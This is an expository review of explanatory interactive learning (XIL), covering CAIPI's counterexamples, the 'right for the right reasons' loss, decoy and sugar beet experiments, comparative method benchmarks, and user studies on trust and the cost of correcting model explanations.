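# The influence and reception of Stefano Teso's explanatory interactive learning

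## The 2019 proposal and who took it up

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of training a machine-learning model in which the model shows a person a prediction and an explanation of it, and the person can correct either one. Stefano Teso, then at KU Leuven, and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed it in a 2018 preprint and presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society in January 2019. They also published a first working method, CAIPI, which uses an explanation tool called LIME. The name refers to the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.

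XIL grew out of active learning, a family of methods for cases where labels are expensive or take up experts' time. An active learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks the example whose label is expected to improve the model most, and a person labels it without seeing the model's prediction or the reasons for it. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) objected that such an annotator has no basis for trusting the finished model and no way to notice when it is right for the wrong reasons.

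Wrong reasons often come from a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. A model that relies on a confounder has learned a shortcut, which fails once the confounder is absent. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out posts from the same source and 57% on web pages about the same two subjects. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts contained the same confounder, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

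An attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction, can reveal it. Two ways of computing these maps recur throughout the XIL literature. One is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, deleting some words or greying out some patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The largest weights in the linear model identify the words or patches that mattered.

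Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. The method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues explained in *Grad-CAM* (2016), averages the gradient of a class score over each grid to find how much that grid matters, then sums the grids, weighted by those averages. Setting negative values to zero leaves a heat map of the regions that count in favour of the class.

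### The CAIPI loop

CAIPI wraps an explainer and a correction step around an ordinary active learner. One round runs as follows.

1. The active learner selects an example from the unlabelled pool by whatever rule it already uses, such as closeness to the decision boundary.
2. The current model predicts the label.
3. The explainer (LIME in the 2019 experiments) picks out the few components that contributed most to the prediction.
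4. The user looks at the example, the prediction and the explanation together, and corrects what is wrong.
5. CAIPI converts any correction of the explanation into counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label and the irrelevant part changed.
6. The example and its counterexamples join the training set, the model retrains, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

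In step 4, the user does nothing if the prediction and the explanation are both right. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label, as in any active learning. Teso and Kersting count the explanation as wrong too in this case, but do not ask the user to correct it. Active learning had no way to handle a right prediction with a wrong explanation. In that case, the user lists the highlighted components that she considers irrelevant. She does not have to supply the correct reasons, so the model still does not use any relevant word it had left out.

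For each component on the list, CAIPI makes a fixed number of copies, *c*. If *c* is five, three irrelevant words give fifteen new texts. The changed component can take a random value, a chosen alternative, or a value from another training example of the same class. The last option looks weak against the confounders that matter most, because if every horse photo has the same watermark, copying that corner from another horse photo changes nothing.

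Teso and Kersting justify the copying with a linear classifier. Suppose the score of an example is $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2$, where only the feature $\phi_1$ is relevant, and training requires a score of at least 1 for every positive example. For a positive example with $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 1$, the weights (0, 1), which use only the irrelevant feature, meet the requirement as well as the weights (1, 0), so the label alone gives no reason to prefer either. If a counterexample is added with the same label and the same $\phi_1$ but with $\phi_2 = -1$, the weights (1, 0) still give it a score of 1, while the weights (0, 1) misclassify it with a score of −1.

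The general argument is similar. A max-margin classifier, which keeps the widest possible gap between the classes, depends only on the examples at the edge of that gap, all of which have a score of exactly 1. If two counterexamples lie at the edge, their scores are equal. They differ only in $\phi_2$, so the difference between their scores is $w_2$ times the difference in $\phi_2$. Since this product is zero, $w_2$ must be zero.

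That reasoning holds for separable data and for copies that reach the edge of the gap. Even among linear classifiers, the effect depended on the model. In a test with small coloured images, two rules fitted every training image equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one rule or the other. The corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, the best-known max-margin classifier, but clearly shifted a variant that forces most weights to zero towards the favoured rule. Teso and Kersting concluded that explanation feedback works so long as the model can capture the intended concept clearly.

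### The RRR loss

The main alternative to counterexamples is older than CAIPI. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the training data alone and changed the quantity that training minimises. Their "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

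The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. It is large when the model gives a low probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the correct class *k* of example *n*.

The second term contains the corrections. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input *d* of example *n*, such as a pixel, as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if that input changed slightly. It is squared, so any sensitivity to a marked input increases the loss, while unmarked inputs add nothing. The third term is the standard penalty on large model parameters $\theta$.

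The constant $\lambda_1$ sets how much the corrections count. Such constants are normally chosen for the best accuracy on validation data, but that fails if the validation data share the confounder. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. They explain that the loss shrinks gradients on irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge them on relevant ones because even a relevant input should have a small gradient far from a decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how small.

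The RRR loss needs a differentiable model, which rules out decision trees, for example. CAIPI works with any model, but someone has to decide what a sensible random replacement looks like in each domain, and the copies take up storage and training time.

### The decoy experiment

Ross and colleagues also built the test on which the two methods were first compared. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch in a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the brightness of the patch was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 had a white patch and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness was random. A small neural network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test, while the same network reached 96% on ordinary digits. With the patches masked, the RRR loss brought test accuracy back to that level.

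Teso and Kersting applied the same treatment to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of fashion products in ten classes, and compared their counterexamples with the RRR loss.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per training image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per training image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per training image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
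| RRR loss | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Nearly all the gain comes with the first copy. The half-point difference between five copies and the RRR loss is too small to rank the methods, especially as the table gives averages without spread. The table also has no row for the same network on images without patches, so readers cannot tell how much of the lost accuracy the corrections restored.

The amount of feedback matters more for judging the result. Every training image received a correction. With the dataset's standard split of 60,000 training images, adding five copies of each brings the training set to 360,000. A simulated user, a program that knew where each patch was, supplied the corrections. The experiment tested only the counterexamples and left out the rest of the loop, so the active learner didn't choose any examples. The experiment shows that complete and correct feedback removes this shortcut,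 but not how much a person could achieve in an afternoon. An earlier result gives some hope that less feedback could be enough. On a toy problem with two competing rules, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples to switch a network from one rule to the other, but only 50 when every training batch included some of the annotated ones.

### What was new

Both halves of XIL predate 2019. In 2010, Todd Kulesza and others suggested a two-way exchange of explanations between user and system, which they called explanatory debugging. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues then built a working program, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). It sorted messages into hockey and baseball, displayed the words behind each decision, and let users add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance. Of 77 participants, 40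 had these tools and 37 could only label messages. After half an hour, the first group's classifiers scored 0.85 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and the second group's scored 0.77.

That advantage reversed when the researchers re-ran the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The label-only group, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, then scored 0.94 to the other group's 0.87. The program also depended on naive Bayes, a classifier simple enough for users to adjust directly. Users can't do the same with the millions of weights in a neural network.

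Ribeiro and colleagues came closer still to CAIPI. They showed LIME explanations of the atheism classifier to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, asked them which words to delete, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process for three rounds. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, and each finished classifier took under eleven minutes of work. The method already combined explanation, correction and retraining in a loop around a black-box model. But deleting a word removed it from every document, whereas a CAIPI correction applies to one example, and the crowd workers judged explanations without supplying labels.

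Ross and colleagues contributed the loss, the decoy test and, in their closing paragraphs, a proposal to let people guide models interactively. Their own method used masks that were fixed before training.

In 2019, Teso and Kersting made correcting explanations a regular part of active learning, alongside providing labels. Their method works with any classifier and any explainer that scores individual predictions. They also gave the approach a name under which later methods could be compared.

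### The spread of the idea

The May 2018 preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), already had the method and the main results. It also included a paragraph on mental effort that the conference version lacks. Teso and Kersting warned that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw the user's attention to the wrong things, so they suggested switching them on only after some rounds. Critics later made the same point about the burden on users.

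The first large extension came from Darmstadt, in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer et al., 2020). The team worked with plant scientists on a network that recognised diseased sugar beet leaves partly by the gel beneath them. They moved the RRR penalty from the input pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. They also wrote counterexamples and the RRR loss as two branches of a single algorithm, and so the loss, which dates from 2017, came to count as a XIL method. Teso, by then at the University of Trento, was one of the nine authors and helped design the study and extend the methods. Kersting and the plant scientist Anne-Katrin Mahlein directed the research.

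After that, the two founders' research partly diverged. In 2021, Kersting and his group members Wolfgang Stammer and Patrick Schramowski published a method at the computer vision conference CVPR that let users correct a model's concepts, such as shape or colour, where earlier methods worked on pixels. In 2023, Felix Friedrich and the same three published a typology of XIL methods with an experimental comparison. Teso was not an author of either paper. His group in Trento turned to mislabelled training data and to models with explanations built into their design.

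*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), a survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues from IBM and the health company Optum, brought the two lines of work back together. It treats CAIPI as the original implementation of XIL but credits explanatory debugging as the first framework to use explanations in interactive learning. Because Teso co-wrote the survey, this is fairly strong evidence that explanatory debugging came first.

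Outside these two groups, the clearest direct use of CAIPI came from Ute Schmid's group in Bamberg, which adapted it to medical images in 2022. Many other methods have the same purpose but a different origin. HINT, for example, rewards a network for relying on regions that people consider relevant. Its developers designed it for training on annotations collected beforehand, and Schramowski and colleagues later noted that it would fit into the XIL loop. Researchers at IBM built systems that let users edit a model's behaviour through if-then rules. Teso and colleagues compare one of these systems to CAIPI, but the similarity does not show that it was derived from CAIPI. Teso or Kersting co-wrote a large share of the work that adopts the XIL loop or one of its methods.

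In the causal branch of this work, a 2023 paper from Kersting's circle replaced the attribution map with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. An expert and the system adjust the diagram until it matches the expert's understanding. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) traces this line back to XIL and extends its explanations to data that change over time. It improves how explanations are generated rather than how they are corrected.

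*Learning to Select Like Humans* (Uddin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim in medical imaging. Its method chooses which scans to add to a training set by combining a score for the model's uncertainty with a score for how poorly its Grad-CAM map overlaps with the region a radiologist has outlined. A network trained on 570 brain scans chosen this way reached 77% accuracy, compared with 58% for scans chosen at random. The second score addresses a gap in CAIPI, whose usual selection rules favour uncertain examples and can miss a confident prediction that rests on a shortcut. But nobody reviews explanations during training. The method reduces the number of labels needed, but the second score can be computed only for scans on which an expert has already outlined the relevant region, which takes more work than labelling them.

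## Experiments with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting tested their counterexamples on patches they had added to the images, so they knew from the start what the model should ignore. In the sugar beet study, the confounder was unplanned. Schramowski and colleagues infected sugar beet plants with a leaf fungus, cut small discs from infected and healthy leaves, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed most discs on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, some invisible to the eye. This gave 2,410 images, 1,906 of them of infected leaves. The team also made ordinary colour images by keeping only the red, green and blue bands.

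A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, and one trained on the colour images reached 89%. Both figures weight healthy and infected leaves equally, so guessing would score 50%. The 99% looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the hyperspectral network relied on the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for infected ones, even where the spots were clearly visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflects light differently.

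A plant physiologist studied the predictions and maps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. The team used this one judgement to make a mask for every image that covered everything except the leaf, then retrained both networks from scratch with the Grad-CAM version of the RRR loss. The expert was real, but she did not correct images one at a time, so the study gives little evidence of how much effort a full round of XIL would have taken her.

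| Images used for testing | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original | 89% | 87% |

The drop from 99% to 95% is expected, because the original test images contain the same agar and the corrected network no longer benefits from it. The more important test is on images without the confounder. The team had none, so they made two sets by filling the background of the test images with a constant value per band. The corrected network did better by 6 points on one set and 32 on the other, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of filling.

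The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, which should not happen if it had stopped using the background altogether. It may still have used the background to some extent, or the artificial images may have been too unlike anything in training. Determining which would require photographs of leaves on a different surface.

Schramowski and colleagues tried to correct the colour network with penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable maps in every run. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly uses wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. A correction can remove a shortcut, but the network still needs other features in the data to tell the classes apart.

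The same paper has a case closer to the watermark example. In a set of photographs of five kinds of object, only the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the network used the tag to recognize them. After retraining with the RRR loss, the tag disappeared from the explanations, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Without a separate test on untagged horses, the experiment does not show that the network became more reliable.

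### Correcting a concept instead of a region

A user can mask agar or a source tag because each takes up its own part of the image, but an object's colour covers the same area as the object itself. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with handwritten digits, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours change in the test. A simple network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. When it mistook a 0 for a 9 because of the colour, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the 0, which is the correct region, so the user has nothing to cross out. The map shows which region the network used, but not which property of that region.

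Their remedy splits the model in two. A concept module finds the objects in an image and fills in a table with one row for each object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. A reasoning module then predicts the class from the table alone. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, scores how much each cell contributed to the prediction, and the user corrects those scores instead of pixels. To make the model ignore gray, the user marks the "gray" column as irrelevant for every object in every image, and the RRR loss penalises any reliance on it.

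To test this, the team built CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes in three classes, each with 3,000 training and 750 test images.

- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in training and takes random colours in the test.
- Class 2 contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test.
- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no confounder.

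| Model | Test accuracy without corrections | Test accuracy with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, corrected on image regions | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Two-module model, corrected on concepts | 81.7% | 91.3% |

Region corrections made the maps much tidier but changed almost nothing else. According to the appendix to *Right for the Right Concept*, the ordinary network recognised 12% of the class 1 test images both before and after the corrections. Concept corrections improved the split model's result by almost 10 points, but much of its advantage over the ordinary network existed before any correction, because it started 11 points ahead.

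Region corrections did help on CLEVR-Hans7, a version with seven classes. They raised the ordinary network from 84.5% to 89.3%, a slightly larger gain than concept corrections gave the two-module model (91.0% to 95.0%). According to the appendix, the larger set may be easier from the start because large gray cubes appear more often in scenes of other classes, which makes gray a weaker clue.

The simulated corrections in these tests also gave the model far more information than pointing out a mistake would, because they drew on the complete rule for each class and specified which attributes to use. Stammer and colleagues had already trained the concept module on scenes with every attribute labelled, so the experiment assumes that "gray" in the table means gray.

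A more realistic test used a single piece of negative feedback, "never use gray", applied to all images at once. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, a large return on one sentence of feedback. But accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since each class has the same number of test images, the average for classes 2 and 3 follows from the table:

$$\frac{3 \times 81.71 - 52.98}{2} = 96.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{3 \times 83.26 - 83.59}{2} = 83.1$$

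By this calculation, which Stammer and colleagues do not make, the other two classes lost 13 points on average. They do not explain the loss. Neither class depends on gray, though class 2 had its own confounder, which the rule did not address. The figures also vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for the overall result after the correction. The appendix shows the uncorrected model at 72% on class 1, not 53%, possibly because it plots a single run. The global rule clearly helped the class it was aimed at, but there is no good evidence that it improved the model overall.

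### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these studies used its own data and measure of success. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods on the same tests. It describes any XIL method by four modules. Select chooses the examples, Explain produces the explanations, Obtain collects the user's feedback, and Revise changes the model. In the experiments, Select chose examples at random for all six methods, so this comparison, like the 2019 one, leaves out the active learner.

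Four of the methods penalise reliance on a marked region and differ in how they measure it. RRR uses input gradients, and RRR-G, the version from the sugar beet study, uses Grad-CAM. RBR uses influence functions, which require second derivatives and a lot of computation. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which separates the marked region's contribution from that of the rest of the image. HINT instead rewards attention to the relevant region. CE uses CAIPI's counterexamples.

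The tests used digit and Fashion-MNIST images with decoy patches, and ISIC19, a collection of skin lesion photographs, some of which show a coloured patch next to the lesion. The figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
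| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The top row gives the comparison that was missing in 2019, though with a different network. On Fashion-MNIST, RRR recovered all the accuracy lost to the decoys, RBR and counterexamples nearly all, RRR-G and CDEP about two-thirds, and HINT none. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding attention to the clothes isn't enough to overcome the patch. A network can attend to the clothes and still use the patch.

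No method improved accuracy on the skin images. The test may have been too easy to show a gain, because the team had removed all images with coloured patches from the test set, so relying on patches could not cause errors there. In the decoy tests, the patches have random shades that mislead the network. The network may also have replaced one shortcut with another. After correction with RRR, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a confounder the team had not known about.

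#### The wrong-reason score

A swap like that cannot be detected from accuracy, so Friedrich and colleagues added a second measure, the wrong-reason score. It is the share of the confounder's area that an attribution map marks as important. To compute it, they scale the map to values between 0 and 1 and count a pixel as important if its value exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all test maps.

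On the decoy digits, RRR cut the score from 23.1% to 0 when the map came from input gradients, which RRR penalises during training. The score fell only from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME, which RRR does not use in training, and from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM. A perfect score on the explainer used for training is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network ignores the patch. Yet the same network had fully recovered its test accuracy, so it is unclear whether it still used the patch a little or LIME's map was wrong.

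On the skin images, RRR-G cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9% without changing accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that XIL works even where accuracy doesn't improve. That reading seems too generous, because the training penalised the same Grad-CAM maps that the score is based on.

In a follow-up, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained against several explainers at once by adding up the penalties of RRR, RRR-G and RBR. This reduced some of the differences between the explainers' maps, but the map from an explainer left out of training could still differ. On the decoy digits, the combination scored 0 with input gradients and 3.5% with Grad-CAM, at 98.3% accuracy. With LIME, which was left out of training, it still scored 27.9%, though this was the lowest of any combination of these penalties. On Fashion-MNIST, adding RRR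 to HINT raised accuracy from 58.2% to 89.4%, the same as RRR alone. Each extra explainer also adds computation to training.

#### Faulty and scarce feedback

The typology also tested the effect of mistakes by the simulated user. *Arbitrary* feedback marked a small rectangle that touched neither the object nor the patch, and *incomplete* feedback marked half of what it should have. The table gives the change in accuracy on decoy Fashion-MNIST, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

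| Feedback | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | +1.4 | +7.9 | −37.3 | +12.2 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Incomplete | +24.2 | +12.4 | +16.0 | +16.8 | +21.0 | +3.4 |
| Correct | +31.1 | +20.3 | +29.3 | +18.4 | −0.1 | +29.4 |

Arbitrary feedback contains no information about the patch, so it should have no effect. CDEP still gained two-thirds as much accuracy from it as from correct feedback, and almost as much on the decoy digits (17.8 points against 18.2). CDEP's accuracy gains therefore depend little on what the user says, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the method fails this sanity check. RBR's accuracy collapsed under the same feedback.

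Friedrich and colleagues also describe incomplete feedback as nearly on par with correct feedback, which is true of RRR on the digits but not of counterexamples. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit because a copy with half a patch still contains the confounder. HINT gained 21 points from half the mask but nothing from the whole one, which suggests that its failure on Fashion-MNIST was partly due to unstable training.

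The most encouraging result is that RRR overcame the decoys with corrections for only a few dozen randomly chosen images out of the 60,000 in the training set, which a person could mark in one sitting. Counterexamples required corrections for considerably more images. However, every decoy image has the same kind of patch in one of four corners, so one correction carries over easily to the rest, and confounders in real data are rarely so uniform. Simulated corrections are also unaffected by fatigue or the order of the examples. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) tested whether that order affects people's answers.

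### Large pre-trained models

The decoy experiments trained small networks from scratch. Most practical systems now start from a model that someone else has trained on a very large dataset, and Friedrich and colleagues suggested studying such models in future work.

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the original methods, on a modest scale, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained them to classify people as male or female from 1,830 pictures. To simulate feedback, they used existing outlines of each person and marked everything outside the outline as irrelevant. They tested CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two in 22 configurations.

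The uncorrected network scored 74.6%. Two configurations did better, the best reaching 75.4%, a difference of about two of the 257 test images. The other 20 did worse, some by more than 10 points. The maps did improve. With five counterexamples per picture, CAIPI raised the overlap between map and person from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. As in the horse experiment, the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so part of the lost accuracy may come from giving up background clues that happened to work.

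Corrections usually worked better on pictures that the network had classified correctly with high confidence than on uncertain ones, whereas CAIPI usually selects uncertain examples.

Larger gains come from a method that leaves the user out. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, worked with four modern image classifiers, including DINOv2, and only 1,500 training images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as a bird's long beak, and a segmentation model finds them in each image. Together they form a mask $S$. Fine-tuning then minimises

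$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $\Phi_p$ is the relevance, from 0 to 1, that an attribution method assigns to pixel *p*, and $\bar S$ is everything outside the mask. The first term rewards relevance on the concepts, as HINT does, and the second penalises it elsewhere, as RRR does. Another term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were before.

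The improvement carried over to the 500 classes left out of the fine-tuning. For those classes, accuracy rose by an average of 8.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because standard models fail on them, and by 6.5 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed. These gains on the harder images are better evidence than a tidier map, because the images differ from the training images in the way that should expose a shortcut. Still, the best of the four models correctly classified only 31% of the ImageNet-A photographs from the left-out classes.

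Elisha and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. Fine-tuning with the full loss raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of ViT-B, one of the four models, from 16.1% to 24.1%. Without the penalty, accuracy reached only 19.1%, but removing the reward left it at 24.1%. This agrees with HINT's trouble on Fashion-MNIST, although on drawings and sculptures the reward mattered more than the penalty. The original RRR loss also helped, but less. On a test with rotated objects, it raised ViT-B's accuracy from 40.3% to 44.8%, while the new method raised it to 52.2%.

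In the sugar beet study, the physiologist's corrections amounted to "look only at the leaf", so automatic masks could probably have replaced them. Such masks could not express "never use gray", and they depend on the language model to identify what matters in each class. Its output is likely to be right for a familiar animal, but much less so for a scientific question on which even experts are unsure.

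People still help find faults in large models. *From What to How* (2025) used a program to flag internal components of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, when they contributed more than expected to a prediction. People then inspected the flagged components and found more than 220 failure cases, including shortcuts. Larger versions of CLIP were more robust. The study did not correct the faults it found.

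The evidence for language models is thinner. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews attempts to train BERT-like models, which are far smaller than current chatbots, on words that people had marked as relevant. Some models improved on new kinds of text and others did not, and no one had systematically compared the approaches across a wide range of tasks.

A different approach, used as a test case in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), edits a classifier without retraining the underlying language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the language model's internal activity into features, a small auxiliary classifier identifies those that best predict the confounder, and the method sets them to zero. This comes close to the "never use gray" rule, but training the auxiliary classifier requires examples labelled for the confounder, so someone must already know about the shortcut.

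## Studies with people and the cost of correcting explanations

Alongside their simulations, Teso and Kersting ran a study of trust with 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The students learned that a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white image counts as positive if both top corners are white. They then followed a scripted AI system through three sessions of five images each. In every session, the system got the first three images wrong and the last two right, and an annotator gave it the correct label each time.

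The sessions differed only in their explanations. The first session had none. In the other two, the explanations marked the two pixels that mattered most to the prediction. The marks settled on the two top corners from the fourth image onwards in the second session, but never did in the third session. After each session, the students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table gives the number who answered yes.

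| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 11 (65%) | 13 (76%) | 5 (29%) |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 (35%) | 11 (65%) | 2 (12%) |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 7 (41%) |

The predictions were the same in every session, but far fewer students believed that the system classified images correctly after they saw wrong explanations. After correct explanations, five more students believed that it had learned the rule. That is a small difference, and Teso and Kersting report no statistical test. Each student also saw all three sessions, so students may have guessed the expected answers by comparing the sessions.

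Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for the sugar beet paper. They recruited 106 people through Facebook and a computer science students' forum in Darmstadt, and randomly assigned 33 to see no explanations, 36 to see correct ones and 37 to see wrong ones. Everyone viewed 30 images while the system's accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%. The wrong explanations came to reflect a different rule, in which the two top right pixels must be white. At the end, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation.

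Overall trust was significantly lower with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.0003) or with none (p = 0.0016). It did not differ significantly between correct explanations and none. The larger study therefore does not clearly support the idea that correct explanations raise trust, although its questionnaire covered trust more broadly than the 2019 questions did.

After each stage, participants also rated how much they trusted that the system had learned the correct rule. These ratings rose significantly between the first and last stages in the groups that saw correct explanations or none, but not in the group that saw wrong explanations, even though the system made no mistakes in the last ten images. People seem to notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons, but in this study the correct rule involved only two pixels and participants knew it in advance.

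In both studies, participants only watched while a scripted annotator supplied the labels, and nobody corrected an explanation. Neither study can show how much work corrections take, or whether people trust a model more after correcting it themselves.

### Explanations for annotators

A study at IBM came closer to real annotation. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They analysed the answers of 36 participants, 12 in each of three groups. The first group labelled examples as in ordinary active learning. The second also saw the model's prediction. The third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it.

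Each participant answered 20 queries from an early model, which started with two labelled examples, and 20 from a late model, which had already learned from 200 simulated answers. Both models were logistic regressions, simple enough to retrain after every answer. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points and participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Labels only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
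|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain, early model | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Accuracy gain, late model | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Workload, early model | 2.08 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| Workload, late model | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3.14 |
| Satisfaction, early model | 4.23 | 3.69 | 3.31 |
| Satisfaction, late model | 4.18 | 3.63 | 3.35 |

The gains in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 12 people in each, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference. The model learned only from the labels, so the study also did not test corrections. The third group rated and commented on the explanations, but Ghai and colleagues left using that feedback to future work.

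Explanations helped people judge how much the model had improved. Those who saw them trusted the early model less than the late one (2.42 against 2.99 out of 5), a significantly different pattern from that in the labels-only group. Participants with no knowledge of AI trusted the model far too readily when they could only give labels.

Average workload was higher with explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for people who knew something about AI. Ghai and colleagues suggest that these participants examined the explanations more carefully. Satisfaction fell only among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

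The most worrying result for XIL is that participants who had done badly in 20 practice questions gave less accurate labels when they saw explanations than when they saw predictions alone. They were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Participants who had done well in the practice questions gave more accurate labels with explanations. XIL depends on users who can see that a reason is wrong, but here bad reasons seem to have persuaded the people least able to judge them. Several of these effects only just reach statistical significance, and they come from splitting groups of 12, so they need to be tested in a larger study.

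In CAIPI, users are meant to correct an explanation when they accept the prediction but reject the reasons for it. Ghai and colleagues found weak evidence (p = 0.10) that this is less common than the opposite case, in which people reject a prediction but still give its explanation a fairly good rating. If this holds up, CAIPI would receive fewer corrections from real people than from a simulated user, which reports every fault.

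### The objection about cost

Schramowski and colleagues, who helped develop XIL, wrote that annotating explanations can be "time consuming" and that nobody yet knew how many interactions a model needs before it is good enough. They called for ways of choosing examples that would minimize the user's work.

In medicine, the annotator also has to be an expert. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan, Yu and colleagues call it "too expensive" to mark the relevant pixels in every image of a skin lesion dataset. They also reject the concept corrections that Stammer and colleagues tested on CLEVR-Hans, because someone would first have to identify and label every concept that could matter.

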